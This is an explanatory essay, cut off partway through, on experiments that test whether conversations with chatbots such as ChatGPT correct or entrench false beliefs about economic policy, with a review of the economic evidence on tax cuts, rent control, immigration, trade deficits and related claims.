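# Can talking with a chatbot correct or entrench false beliefs about economic policy?

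## Economic misconceptions and earlier attempts to correct them

An economic misconception is a widely held claim about how the economy works that most academic economists reject. One example is the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves by stimulating so much growth that the government collects more money than it would have without them. Suppose someone who believes this defends it to a chatbot over several messages. The chatbot might explain what happened to revenue after past tax cuts, and the person might come away less sure. It might instead agree with the claim and supply better arguments for it than the person started with. Or the person might read the counter-evidence, argue back and end up more convinced than before.

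Researchers have begun to study such conversations in experiments. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 people in the United States talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The question is whether conversations like these correct or entrench false beliefs about economic policy, and what determines the outcome. A false belief is entrenched if the person holds it more strongly after the conversation than before.

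A chatbot is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which developers train on an enormous amount of text until it can plausibly continue any text it receives. That text starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company or researcher writes in advance and the user normally never sees. The user and the chatbot then alternate messages, called turns, and a user's message and the reply to it make up a round. For every new reply, the model receives the system prompt and all the earlier turns again, so it can answer a point the user made several messages ago. A researcher can therefore make the same chatbot argue against a belief, or merely discuss it, by changing a few sentences of the system prompt.

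Having a misconception is different from not knowing. Someone who has never thought about tax cuts and revenue is uninformed, while someone who is confident that the cuts raised revenue is misinformed and may vote on that belief. Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, take this distinction from the political scientist James Kuklinski and his colleagues, who surveyed Illinois residents about welfare programmes and found that the least informed people were the most confident in their answers. Both conditions differ from a policy attitude, which is support for or opposition to a policy. Someone who accepts that tax cuts lose revenue but still wants them, because they prefer a smaller government, has made no factual error.

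### How far the public is from economists

Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, put 19 policy statements to samples of roughly 1,000 American households and compared the answers with those of a University of Chicago panel of 41 economists from leading US universities. The share agreeing with a statement differed by 35 percentage points on average. The size of the gap varied enormously from one statement to the next:

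| Statement (shortened) | Public agreeing | Economists agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy American" rules help manufacturing employment | 76% | 11% |
| The NAFTA trade agreement left US citizens better off on average | 46% | 95% |
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than car standards | 23% | 93% |
| Stock prices are hard to predict | 55% | 100% |
| School vouchers would leave most students better off | 56% | 51% |

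The public tended to disagree most with the economists on the questions where economists most agreed with each other, although with only 19 questions the statistical evidence for that pattern is weak. Politics explains little of the average gap between the two groups, which shrank only from 35 points to 30 when Sapienza and Zingales kept just the members of the public whose political views and trust in markets resembled the economists'.

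For three of the questions, the two researchers tried to change people's views by first telling some respondents that nearly all economic experts agreed on the answer. Belief that NAFTA had been good for the country rose from 46 to 51 percent, and preference for the carbon tax rose from 23 to 26 percent, but belief that stock prices are hard to predict fell from 55 to 42 percent. Further questions suggested why. Most people already knew that car standards make cars more expensive. When the interviewers offered supporters of the standards a government promise to return the carbon tax money through other tax cuts, only 17 percent changed their minds, and about half of the rest said they did not trust the government to pay it back. Their resistance seems to reflect doubt about an assumption the economists had left unstated more than an error about economics.

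A smaller comparison about a decade later found the same kind of gap on newer topics. According to the Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ on big policy questions*, 80 percent of public respondents who gave an opinion wanted a law against "price gouging" (charging excessive prices during a market shock), compared with 7 percent of the economists. The public sample was only 100 people, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

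It is less clear how firmly people hold these views. In *The People and the Experts*, Nordhaus and Rivers (2023) gave identical questions to 2,056 US adults and 36 economists, and scored each answer from −1 (complete disagreement with the expert answer) to +1 (complete agreement). On the benefits of free trade, the economists averaged 0.62 and the public −0.04. Nordhaus and Rivers take scores near zero to mean that people are uninformed rather than wrong. As further evidence, they report that a quarter of answers were "don't know" and that about 15 percent of respondents changed sides when the question was reversed. But the public's free-trade scores had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.60, which is far too wide for a population that simply has no view. Many people must have been on the wrong side of the question and a similar number on the right side, so their scores averaged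 out near zero.

The same people can be guessing about one housing question and hold a settled conviction about another. In *The Folk Economics of Housing*, Elmendorf, Nall and Oklobdzija (2025) surveyed urban and suburban Americans and found that only a minority expected a large increase in a region's housing supply to lower prices or rents. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Housing supply skepticism* (2025), Elmendorf put that minority at 30 to 40 percent, and added that people who took the survey again months later answered about as consistently as if they were guessing. Virtually everyone understood, however, that a shortage of new cars makes used cars more expensive. The same respondents were also very consistent between surveys in blaming developers and landlords for high housing costs. Large majorities in both parties favoured price controls, while only 2 percent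 of the Chicago panel said in 2012 that rent control had improved affordable housing in New York and San Francisco, according to *A visual essay in housing economics*. It is much easier for a chatbot to talk someone out of a guess about housing supply than to shift a settled conviction about landlords.

### Written corrections and the backfire effect

For years the best-known finding about correcting political falsehoods was that a correction can strengthen people's belief in them. The finding comes from four experiments that Nyhan and Reifler ran in 2005 and 2006 with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. One of the experiments concerned the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves.

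All the students in that experiment read a mock news article in which President George W. Bush said his tax relief had "helped increase revenues to the Treasury". A randomly chosen group also read a correction stating that revenues had fallen from $2 trillion in 2000 to $1.8 trillion in 2003, and that in 2004 they were at their lowest share of the economy since 1959. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue. Among students who were not conservatives, 31 percent agreed without the correction and 28 percent with it. Among conservatives, 36 percent agreed without the correction and 67 percent with it.

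The researchers expected the effect of a correction to depend on ideology, which they measured on a seven-point scale from very liberal (−3) to very conservative (+3). Their estimate for the tax article comes to:

effect of the correction = 0.148 + 0.198 × ideology

A positive number means the correction strengthened the false belief. The formula gives a rise of about 0.74 points on the five-point scale for a very conservative student and a fall of about 0.45 points for a very liberal one.

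Nyhan and Reifler explained this by motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept facts that support what one already believes and look for flaws in those that don't. Usually this would only make a correction fail. A correction backfires only if the reader thinks up so many counter-arguments that they end up with more reasons for the belief in mind than before. Distrust of the newspaper would not produce this effect, since a reader who distrusts a paper can just ignore it. The researchers also labelled the article as coming from either the *New York Times* or Fox News, and the label made no detectable difference, though they conceded that changing the masthead may have been too subtle.

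The other three experiments gave mixed results. A correction about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction backfired among conservatives in 2005, but a version with simpler wording moved conservatives towards the truth in 2006. A correction of the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research (he had limited federal funding for it) worked on centrists and conservatives but had no measurable effect on liberals. Corrections therefore backfired in two of the four experiments. The samples were also small. The tax experiment included 60 conservatives, and if about half of them read each version, the jump from 36 to 67 percent represents nine or ten students.

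Larger studies have mostly failed to find the backfire effect. Tom Wood and Ethan Porter showed more than 10,000 people misleading statements by politicians of both parties, with and without corrections, on 52 topics. Corrections significantly moved beliefs towards the facts on 85 percent of issues among liberals, 96 percent among moderates and 83 percent among conservatives, according to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018). In one mock article, Donald Trump claimed that his tax plan would increase federal revenue, which is similar to the claim in the 2006 experiment, and correcting it did not backfire either. An earlier draft of the study covered 36 topics and found backfire only on Iraq's weapons, where it depended on how the correction was phrased (Poynter, 2016). *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) found no evidence of backfire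 in three further survey experiments, run under conditions that should favour it in theory.

Based on this evidence, a written correction of an economic claim will usually help a little and rarely do harm. It is less clear whether this applies to conversation. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Flynn and Li take Wood and Porter's results as support for the idea that most people avoid the mental effort of arguing against a correction. People can avoid that effort when they read a news article, but in a chatbot conversation they have to type a reply, and they may naturally answer an unwelcome fact with a counter-argument.

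### Explaining how a policy works

Some economists have tried teaching the mechanism behind a fact instead of correcting only the fact. In *Understanding Tax Policy*, Stantcheva (2020) showed Americans instructional videos about income and estate taxes. One video covered who gains and who loses from a tax (redistribution), another covered what taxes do to economic activity (efficiency), and a third, the "Economist" video, covered both and emphasized the trade-off between them. The redistribution and Economist videos raised support for more progressive taxes, while the efficiency video had no effect on it.

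The efficiency video did not change support for progressive taxes. This suggests that correcting the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves may not change people's views on tax policy either, since that claim is also about efficiency. Stantcheva traced the disagreement between Democrats and Republicans to different ideas of fairness and views of government, not to different beliefs about what taxes do to the economy. Viewers may still have learned something from the video without changing their policy preferences. Stantcheva's *Understanding Economics* extends the same mix of surveys and experiments to health insurance and trade.

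Explaining how housing supply affects prices did change people's beliefs about it. The three researchers who ran the housing surveys gave people either a dry summary of economic research, an analogy with the car market, or a video of under two minutes in which an advocacy group compared the housing market to a cruel game of musical chairs. Elmendorf told the American Economic Association that all three changed people's beliefs about supply and prices and their policy preferences, and that the video had by far the largest effect. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How to persuade to YIMBY?* (2024) gives effects of 0.15 to 0.3 standard deviations. An effect of 0.3 would move a person from the middle of the range of opinion to above roughly 62 percent of the others. Elmendorf attributes the large response to people having barely any prior view to give up. The treatments did not significantly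 change how likely people were to write to their lawmakers.

There is some evidence that lessons of this sort can last. In *Teach, don't give?*, McMahon, Rholes and Rickards (2026) explained economic mechanisms to consumers and found that the consumers' predictions about the economy came to resemble those of experts, and still did months later.

### The conspiracy-belief experiment

A video gives every viewer the same argument. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that using the same argument for everyone was why attempts to debunk conspiracy theories had done so poorly. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, and two believers in the same theory may rely on entirely different evidence, so a general rebuttal can miss what convinced either of them. In early 2024 the three psychologists tested a chatbot that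 could answer each person's own reasons. Their subject was not economics, but later researchers copied the design.

Each participant first described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time but long since surpassed, condensed the description into one sentence, and the participant rated their belief in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis included only people who rated it above 50. A random 60 percent then had a three-round conversation with the same model, whose system prompt gave the person's theory, reasons and rating and told it to persuade them out of the belief. The other 40 percent had a conversation of the same length about a harmless topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. The conversations took a little over eight minutes on average,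 and afterwards participants rated the same sentence again.

In the first study, with 774 people, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the persuasion group than in the comparison group. Just over a quarter of the persuasion group dropped below the midpoint, compared with 2.4 percent of the comparison group. In a second, larger study, the difference was 12.3 points. Costello and colleagues recontacted the first study's participants after ten days and after two months, and found no significant return towards the original belief at either point. About 14 percent did not answer the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original beliefs, the difference would still have been 12.7 points.

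People who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world also moved, but less, by about 6 points. This result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of motivated reasoning, in which committed believers use every counter-argument to strengthen their belief. It fits well enough with a milder version that Nyhan and Reifler had allowed for, in which people resist unwelcome evidence until there is enough of it and it is clear enough.

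The first study's effect was 1.15 standard deviations, several times that of the housing treatments. Part of that difference probably comes from the unit of measurement. The effect was 16.8 points on a 100-point scale, which implies a standard deviation of about 15 points. That is a narrow spread for such a scale, and a narrow spread makes any given shift look bigger in standard deviations. The comparison group received no counter-evidence, so the experiment shows that the conversation worked, but not that it worked better than reading the same facts would have. The participants were also paid American survey-takers who had agreed to the exercise.

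Economic claims may also be harder to argue about than conspiracy theories. Deciding whether a tax cut raised revenue, unlike deciding whether a government faked an event, requires estimating what would have happened without the cut. That estimate rests on the judgement of economists, whom many people do not trust. DiGiuseppe, in *LLMs can Correct Economic Falsehoods When Perceived as Neutral*, started from the conspiracy result and asked whether a chatbot could also correct beliefs that the public holds and orthodox economics rejects.

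## Deciding which economic claims are false

Anyone who wants a chatbot to correct a belief must first show that the belief is false, which can be surprisingly hard in economics. For their experiment, DiGiuseppe and Robison wrote six pairs of statements, each containing an economic misconception and the consensus position, meaning the answer most academic economists give to the same question. They counted people as misinformed on a topic if those people chose the misconception and agreed with it at least moderately. By that standard, 93 percent of the 2,414 people they first surveyed held at least one misconception. A rate that high is a reason to check whether the statements labeled as misconceptions are actually false.

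| Topic | Misconception (shortened) | Consensus position (shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| Tax cuts | Tax cuts "pay for themselves": people work and invest more, the economy grows "and tax revenue rises" | They don't: the extra growth "is usually too small", so revenue falls and the deficit widens |
| Rent control | Local limits on rent increases "have a positive impact on the amount and quality of affordable housing" | The same limits have a negative impact on both |
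| Immigration | An immigrant who takes a job leaves "one less job for a U.S. citizen" | Immigration "expands the economy and can create more jobs" for citizens |
| Trade deficits | They "are bad": when a country buys more abroad than it sells, "factories here shrink and jobs leave" | They "aren't automatically bad" and can bring lower prices and more investment |
| Government budgets | A household in financial trouble has to cut its spending, and the federal government "should do the same" | The government "is not a household", and deficits are "a tool to manage the economy" |
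| Buying American | Buying American-made goods "keeps money and jobs in the US" and makes the country wealthier | It "doesn't make us wealthier": if the goods cost more, people get fewer of them |

The researchers chose the topics so that the errors would not all suit one political party. They gave ChatGPT the two statements and the participant's choice in the system prompt, and told it to argue for "the consensus view held by academic economists". They did not supply any economics, so the model had to determine that view itself.

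Some of the statements also differ from the researchers' summary of them. The article describes the trade misconception as the belief that trade deficits shrink national wealth, but the statement participants read was about factories and jobs and is much closer to the truth.

### False, disputed and value-laden claims

People can disagree with economists without being wrong. It is a factual error to think that cutting US income tax today would raise revenue, because the evidence is against it and almost no economist defends it. A minority of economists do think the same cut would speed up growth. Wanting the cut because you prefer a smaller government is a value judgement, and so is supporting a universal basic income (a regular payment to everybody) because you think nobody should be poor. A chatbot can correct the error about revenue, but it can only explain why economists disagree about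 growth, and there is nothing for it to correct in the value judgements.

Most of the evidence about what economists think comes from the Clark Center at the University of Chicago, formerly the IGM Forum. Its panel supplied the expert answers in Sapienza and Zingales's comparison. Panel members say how far they agree with a statement, rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and can add a comment. The centre publishes the results as raw percentages and weighted by confidence. According to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel*, its questions since September 2022 have used "substantial" for an effect large enough to matter and "measurable" for one whose direction is clear. An economist who denies that a policy would have a substantial effect may therefore still expect a small one.

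A badly worded question can make these polls misleading. The left-leaning Washington think tank CEPR (2015) pointed to a question about whether Thomas Piketty's views on growing inequality were correct. Most of the panel answered no, and Piketty gave the same answer. It is also a mistake to treat every dissent as a sign that the question is open. Klein (2018), in *Dueling Narratives on International Trade*, argues that journalists do this when they put a decidedly minority view on trade next to one that most scholars accept. Both mistakes are hard to spot from the percentages alone, so the evidence behind the votes is at least as important.

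### Tax cuts and revenue

The idea that a tax cut can raise revenue rests on sound reasoning. Revenue equals the tax rate multiplied by the tax base, which is the income or activity being taxed. A lower rate makes working, saving and investing more rewarding, so the base should grow. The Heritage Foundation's *The Laffer Curve* argues that a tax rate of 0 percent raises nothing, and neither does a rate of 100 percent, because nobody would work for no pay. Revenue peaks at some rate in between, and a government taxing above that rate could collect more by cutting it.

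Economists generally accept the Laffer curve but doubt that American tax rates are high enough for a cut to raise revenue. If a government cuts a rate from 35 to 30 percent, it collects $30 instead of $35 on every $100 of income, so taxable income has to grow by about 17 percent to keep revenue the same. Pete Klenow of Stanford, commenting in a 2012 Clark Center poll, thought five years was too short for investment to respond much, so people would have to increase their work by an implausible amount.

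The revenue-maximizing rate depends on the tax. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Taxation*, some early studies put that rate at 30 percent for the corporate tax, when the federal rate was 35 percent and the total was around 39 percent with state and local taxes. If those studies were right, a modest corporate tax cut would have raised revenue, so "No tax cut can ever pay for itself" would be a bad correction. A chatbot can much more confidently reject the claim that the large tax cuts Congress has passed paid for themselves.

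Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated in December 2017 that the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act would cost $1.46 trillion over ten years without counting its effect on growth, and $1.07 trillion counting it. By that estimate, growth would recover about a quarter of the cost. The Trump administration argues that the official forecasts were too pessimistic. In April 2018, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) forecast that the law would reduce real tax revenue through 2024 by about 4 percent, or $1.1 trillion. The White House's *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2026) counters that by 2024 revenue had reached the level the CBO had expected without the law.

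This comparison is weak evidence that the law paid for itself. It uses a forecast from April 2018 to stand in for what would have happened without the tax cut. A pandemic, trillions of dollars of emergency spending and the highest inflation in forty years then affected revenue. Reaching the forecast level in 2024 also doesn't make up for any revenue the government lost in the years before.

The 2025 tax law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, made key parts of the 2017 law permanent. *How Much Would OBBBA Pay For Itself?*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a budget watchdog, compared estimates by six groups of modellers and found none in which the law fully paid for itself. The most optimistic came from the Tax Foundation, which expected economic feedback to recover almost $900 billion, or 22 percent of the cost. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that the House version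 would add $2.8 trillion to deficits between 2025 and 2034 even after counting its economic effects, ABC 17 News reported. The Tax Policy Center's *House's One Big Beautiful Bill Modestly Boosts Short-Term Growth, Hurts Long-Term Outlook* projected that extra borrowing would push up interest rates, and that the government's higher interest payments would more than cancel the gains from growth.

In 2012, the Clark Center polled economists separately about growth and revenue, and the answers differed. Weighted by confidence, 43 percent agreed that an income tax cut would raise national output within five years, 48 percent were uncertain and 9 percent disagreed. But 96 percent disagreed that it would raise total tax revenue, and nobody agreed. In its 2017 *Tax Reforms* poll, the Clark Center asked whether President Trump's plan would pay for itself. Of the 37 economists who answered, 35 disagreed,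 and the other two later said they had misread the question.

The newest poll shows the same pattern. In the Clark Center's *Tax Cuts Extension*, 39 of 42 economists agreed that making the 2017 cuts permanent would substantially increase deficits, and none disagreed. Four agreed that it would measurably increase growth, 20 disagreed and 17 were uncertain. Economists therefore differ on whether tax cuts help growth, but almost none believe that they raise revenue.

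### Rent control and the supply of housing

Rent control keeps a tenant's rent below what the landlord could otherwise charge, so the tenant saves money and is less likely to have to move. Many people conclude that it makes housing more affordable in general. Economists object that landlords respond, for example by selling the flat to an owner-occupier, spending less on repairs or building fewer rental homes. People who arrive later then compete for the homes that are left, which pushes up rents outside the controlled sector.

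Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019), in *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*, studied San Francisco's 1994 extension of rent control to small apartment buildings built before 1980. They compared these buildings with similar ones built just afterwards, which stayed exempt. Rent control made tenants about 20 percent less likely to move, but landlords of the newly controlled buildings cut the supply of rental housing in them by 15 percent, by selling to owner-occupiers and redeveloping. The researchers calculated that this raised rents across the city by 5.1 percent.

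A research brief from the Cato Institute estimates that this increase cost tenants $2.9 billion, with 42 percent of it falling on people who had not yet moved to the city. Residents at the time of the law change seem to have benefited overall, so a tenant who says that rent control helped them may be right.

Kholodilin (2024), in *Rent Control*, counted the results of about 200 studies from many countries. The free-market Institute of Economic Affairs published this summary, but the underlying review appeared in the *Journal of Housing Economics*. For each outcome, the table gives the number of studies that found a fall, no effect or a rise:

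| Outcome | Fall | No effect | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents in controlled homes | 56 | 6 | 3 |
| Housing supply | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| New construction | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| Housing quality | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| How often tenants move | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Rents in uncontrolled homes | 1 | 2 | 14 |

In an earlier count from the same review, controlled rents fell by 9.4 percent on average, according to Smart Cities Dive. A count like this weights careful and poor studies equally and mixes strict rent freezes with mild limits on annual increases. Even so, only one study in each of the supply and construction rows supports the popular claim, and none in the quality row does.

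The economists' statement in the experiment, that rent control has a negative impact, is more open to doubt. The experiment's pair of statements closely resembles the 2012 Chicago poll question. According to PolicyEd's *What do economists think of rent control?*, 95 percent of the poll's panel disagreed that rent limits had had a positive impact. But an economist who thought that rent control had no effect would also have disagreed. Some evidence supports that view for construction. The American University's *How Rent-Control Intensity Relates to Tenant Outcomes in California Cities, 2010–2019* reports no robust evidence that stricter rent control substantially changed how many rental homes a city added. This may be because California law exempts some housing and lets landlords reset the rent when a tenant leaves.

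Later polls included direct questions about harm. In the Clark Center's *Rent Controls and One-armed Economists*, 72 percent of the panel, weighted by confidence, expected a proposed national cap of 5 percent on annual rent increases to substantially reduce the number of apartments for rent, and 7 percent disagreed. The newest poll, the Clark Center's *Housing in New York*, covered a proposed four-year rent freeze in New York's rent-stabilized apartments. Of 41 economists, 32 disagreed that the freeze would substantially improve the availability of affordable housing, 3 agreed and 6 were uncertain. Thirty-three agreed that it would substantially deter private investment. Several economists added that current tenants would gain.

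New York's rent board voted for a freeze anyway in June 2026. Writing in Vital City, a former director of a New York housing council opposed the freeze, although he is one of the few economists who defend rent regulation. He defends regulation because after a few years a tenant has a job nearby and children in the local school, so the landlord can demand an increase that a newcomer, who can look elsewhere, would refuse. He favours rules that let rents rise with inflation or landlords' costs, exempt new buildings, and return the rent to market level between tenants. According to The Journalist's Resource, the economist Richard Arnott traces economists' hostility to rent regulation to the much harsher freezes of the 1940s.

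This dissent does not support the claim that rent control increases the amount and quality of affordable housing. The dispute is mostly about how much harm a well-designed law does and whether protecting existing tenants justifies that harm. Economists can estimate the harm, but weighing the interests of existing tenants against those of newcomers requires a value judgement.

### Immigrants and jobs

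An immigrant's job isn't necessarily one fewer for a citizen, because the number of jobs in an economy isn't fixed. Economists call the assumption that it is fixed the lump-of-labour fallacy. The mistake is easy to make from inside a single workplace, where if a restaurant with one vacancy hires an immigrant, a citizen who applied doesn't get the job. But immigrants also spend their wages, and other people earn a living by selling them things. Their work can also make other workers more useful, as when a builder who finds enough labourers can take on another project and hire an electrician. The labour economist Mark Regets added in Fortune (2026) that a company unable to fill some roles may shut down the operation, and that immigration encourages firms not to move work abroad.

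The best-known test of the claim began in 1980, when Fidel Castro allowed Cubans to leave from the port of Mariel. About 125,000 people sailed to the United States within months, increasing Miami's labour force by about 7 percent. If the number of jobs were fixed, unemployment in the city would have risen by more than 6 percentage points. In a 1990 paper, David Card compared Miami with four similar cities and found virtually no effect on the wages or unemployment of less-skilled workers.

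George Borjas reopened the question in 2017, arguing that Card's groups were too broad because most of the new arrivals had not finished high school. He looked only at non-Hispanic men of working age without a high-school diploma, and found that their wages had fallen by 10 to 30 percent relative to other cities. But the main survey contained only about twenty such men in Miami each year. Michael Clemens and Jennifer Hunt then showed that the survey had begun to include more Black men in that group. Their wages were lower on average, so this change could account for much of the apparent fall, though Borjas disputes that explanation.

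The two sides are still arguing about wages, but neither result supports the statement in the experiment. Even if Borjas is right that immigration seriously hurt a small group of workers, that is very different from one citizen losing a job for every immigrant who gets one. A 2016 National Academies report, written with economists on several sides of the debate, found little or no long-run effect on the overall wages and employment of US-born workers. Where studies found losses, they fell mostly on earlier immigrants and on US-born workers without a high-school diploma.

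The recent fall in immigration allows a test in the opposite direction. Net migration to the United States was an estimated 2.7 million people in 2024 and is projected to be 321,000 in 2026, according to Census Bureau figures in Equitable Growth's *Economic research shows immigration is good for U.S. workers*. If each immigrant had held a job that would otherwise have gone to a citizen, deportations should have opened jobs for citizens. Chloe East and Elizabeth Cox compared places with more and less immigration enforcement and found that US-born workers did not take the vacated jobs, The Washington Times (2026) reported. They wrote that, "if anything", those workers were harmed. The harm appeared among men with at most a high-school education in industries such as construction, farming and hospitality, according to JBizNews' *NBER Study Finds ICE Raids Hurt U.S.-Born Workers*.

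Polls of economists are less help here, because they have covered related questions more than this one. In 2013 the Chicago panel leaned towards the view that more low-skilled immigration would benefit the average American, but many members also thought that low-skilled American workers would lose substantially unless they were compensated. Schladen's *Economists* reported a 2026 survey in which all 21 Ohio economists agreed that cutting immigration would reduce tax revenue, and more than three-quarters expected it to raise consumer prices. Neither poll covered whether a citizen loses a job when an immigrant gets one.

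Some writers argue that American workers gain from lower immigration, and American Affairs published a case for keeping it low over the long term so that they get the full benefit. A chatbot should treat this as an argument about which workers gain and by how much, separate from the claim that one job is lost for every immigrant. Someone can reject that claim and still want less immigration, for economic or other reasons.

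### Trade deficits, factories and jobs

A country runs a trade deficit when it imports more than it exports. Many people worry that each imported product replaces one that a domestic factory could have made. In his April 2025 tariff order, President Trump partly blamed the American goods deficit for "hollowing out" manufacturing, according to the American Action Forum's *What the U.S. Trade Deficit Really Means*.

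Economists start from the fact that a country with a deficit is spending more than it produces. Suppose a country produces $100 worth of goods and services. Households buy $70 worth, the government buys $17 worth, and firms invest $20 in buildings and machines. Total spending is $107, so the country has to get $7 worth from abroad on balance. If it exports $10 worth, it imports $17 worth. National saving is what remains of the $100 after household and government spending, which is $13. Firms invest $20, and foreigners supply the missing $7 by lending to the country or buying assets there. Economists call this the saving-investment identity:

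exports − imports = national saving − investment

10 − 17 = 13 − 20 = −7

Now suppose a tariff cuts imports to $15. If people still want to spend $107 in total, and workers and factories are already busy, $2 worth of goods that used to go abroad must now go to buyers at home. Exports fall to $8 and the deficit is still $7. Exports often fall because the currency strengthens, which makes them more expensive for foreign buyers. Several members of the Clark Center's European panel made this argument in 2025. When the panel was asked whether matching other countries' tariffs and trade barriers would substantially reduce the US trade deficit, 68 percent disagreed and 4 percent agreed, weighted by confidence.

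However, the identity is an accounting relationship and does not show what causes what. In a recession, a tariff might bring idle factories back into use, raising both production and saving. Michael Pettis, a finance professor in Beijing, argues that the imbalance often starts abroad. He says countries such as China hold down consumption and send the surplus savings to the United States, which must absorb them through more debt or more unemployment. Most economists put more weight on American saving and investment decisions, but the identity alone does not disprove his account.

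Imports did close American factories. In 2013, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared areas whose industries competed directly with Chinese goods to areas whose industries did not, and attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports. In a later study with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, they estimated that Chinese imports had eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs in total between 1999 and 2011. Economists call this episode the China shock. Many had expected displaced workers to find other jobs fairly quickly, but in the worst-hit towns they often didn't.

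These studies measured the effect of imports from China, not of the overall trade deficit. If China had bought an equal value of extra American goods, the furniture factories would still have closed, though other firms would have hired more people. The national total is less certain than the local damage, because comparing areas can miss gains they all shared, such as cheaper goods.

Economists agree less about whether a trade deficit is bad than about tax revenue. In 2014 the Clark Center asked economists whether a typical country could make its citizens better off by raising its trade surplus or reducing its trade deficit. Weighted by confidence, 66 percent disagreed, 28 percent were uncertain and 6 percent agreed. According to Chicago Booth, Markus Brunnermeier of Princeton, who was uncertain, noted that export-led growth had worked for China, the Asian Tigers and post-war Germany. Gita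 Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, compared the $901 billion US deficit to chronically high cholesterol (Bove, 2026, *America’s $901 billion trade deficit is like ‘chronically high cholesterol’*). On that view the deficit is a real but slow-moving risk, and tariffs are the wrong way to address it.

### Household budgets and buying American

The comparison between government and household budgets goes wrong because a government's spending is a large part of other people's income. A family that cuts its spending by $100 still earns the same wages, but when a government cuts $100 in a recession, the people who would have received the money earn less, spend less and pay less tax, so the deficit shrinks by less than $100. A national government can also raise taxes, and it can keep replacing old debt with new for far longer than a family can. About 80 percent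 of the Chicago panel agreed in 2012 that the 2009 US stimulus package had reduced unemployment.

Government debt can still do harm. Anil Kashyap of the University of Chicago warned in the Clark Center's poll on extending the tax cuts that current deficits would lead to higher interest rates at some point. The misconception in the experiment also contains the word "should". Someone may understand how governments differ from households and still want their government to spend less, because they distrust politicians with borrowed money or do not want to leave the debt to their children. This makes the statement the least suitable of the six for testing whether a chatbot can correct factual errors.

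"Buy American" is closer to a plain economic error, at least as a claim about national wealth. Suppose an American washing machine costs $800 and an equally good imported one costs $600. Someone who buys the American machine keeps $800 in the country but has $200 less to spend on other things, many of them also American. Dollars spent on imports also return eventually, when foreigners buy American goods or assets. The World Economic Forum's *An economist explains why trade deficits aren't a bad thing* (2018) bases its case for trade on comparative advantage, the principle that countries gain by concentrating on what they can produce relatively cheaply and trading for the rest.

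The washing-machine factory and its workers do gain from the extra sale. Few economists in Sapienza and Zingales's comparison thought that "Buy American" rules helped manufacturing employment. That poll supports the consensus position only indirectly, because its question was about government rules and factory jobs, while the statement in the experiment is about shoppers and national wealth. People may also accept a higher price because they want the country to be able to make its own medicines or weapons in a crisis.

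### Splitting a bundled statement

Most of the six misconceptions are bundled: they join several claims, some of which may be true while others are false. A person who agrees with a bundle could be agreeing with any part of it. The trade statement is the clearest case, because it links a value-laden word ("bad") to a claim about factories and another about jobs. Separating these, and adding two policy claims that people often infer from them, gives the following list:

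| Separate claim | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Competition from imports closed some American factories | True: the China-shock studies measured the losses |
| The trade deficit lowers the total number of jobs in the country | Generally false when the economy is near full employment, less clear in a recession |
| Years of large deficits make a later financial crisis more likely | Disputed, though some leading economists take the risk seriously |
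| Policies that shrink the deficit make citizens better off | Minority view: 6 percent agreed in the 2014 poll |
| Matching other countries' tariffs would substantially reduce the US deficit | Minority view: 4 percent agreed in the 2025 poll |
| Saving factory towns is worth higher prices for everyone | Value judgement |

Someone whose town lost its furniture factory to Chinese competition has good reason to agree that "factories here shrink and jobs leave". If a chatbot persuades them that the whole statement is false, it will have talked them out of a true belief, but the experiment would count this as a successful correction. Including the opposing statement doesn't prevent this problem. Trade deficits can close factories without being "automatically bad", so a well-informed person could reasonably agree with both statements.

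A better chatbot would first ask which part the person believes. It could then agree that imports closed the factory and argue only about whether the trade deficit reduces employment across the country. The tax statement also combines separate claims about work and investment, about growth, and about revenue. When the Clark Center asked economists about growth and revenue separately in 2012, they almost unanimously rejected the claim about revenue but not the one about growth.

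## Measuring whether a conversation changed a belief

Once researchers have a statement they are confident is false, they need to measure how strongly someone believes it before and after the conversation. The simplest method is to show people the statement and ask whether they agree. But some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, a habit called acquiescence bias, and this makes false beliefs look more common than they are.

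Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, measured acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a claim regardless of what it says. They showed some people a claim, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", and showed others its negation. Without the bias, the share accepting the claim should equal the share rejecting the negation. The share accepting the claim was about 12 percentage points higher on a low-quality online survey platform and about 5 points higher on a better one.

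### The two-stage question

DiGiuseppe and Robison avoided asking people to agree or disagree with a single statement. Their method had four steps:

1. The participant reads the misconception and the consensus position together and chooses the one closer to their own view.
2. They rate how strongly they agree with the statement they chose, from 0 ("none at all") to 4 ("a great deal").
3. If they chose the misconception and agree with it at least moderately, they go on to discuss it with the chatbot. Someone who holds several misconceptions gets one of them at random as the topic.
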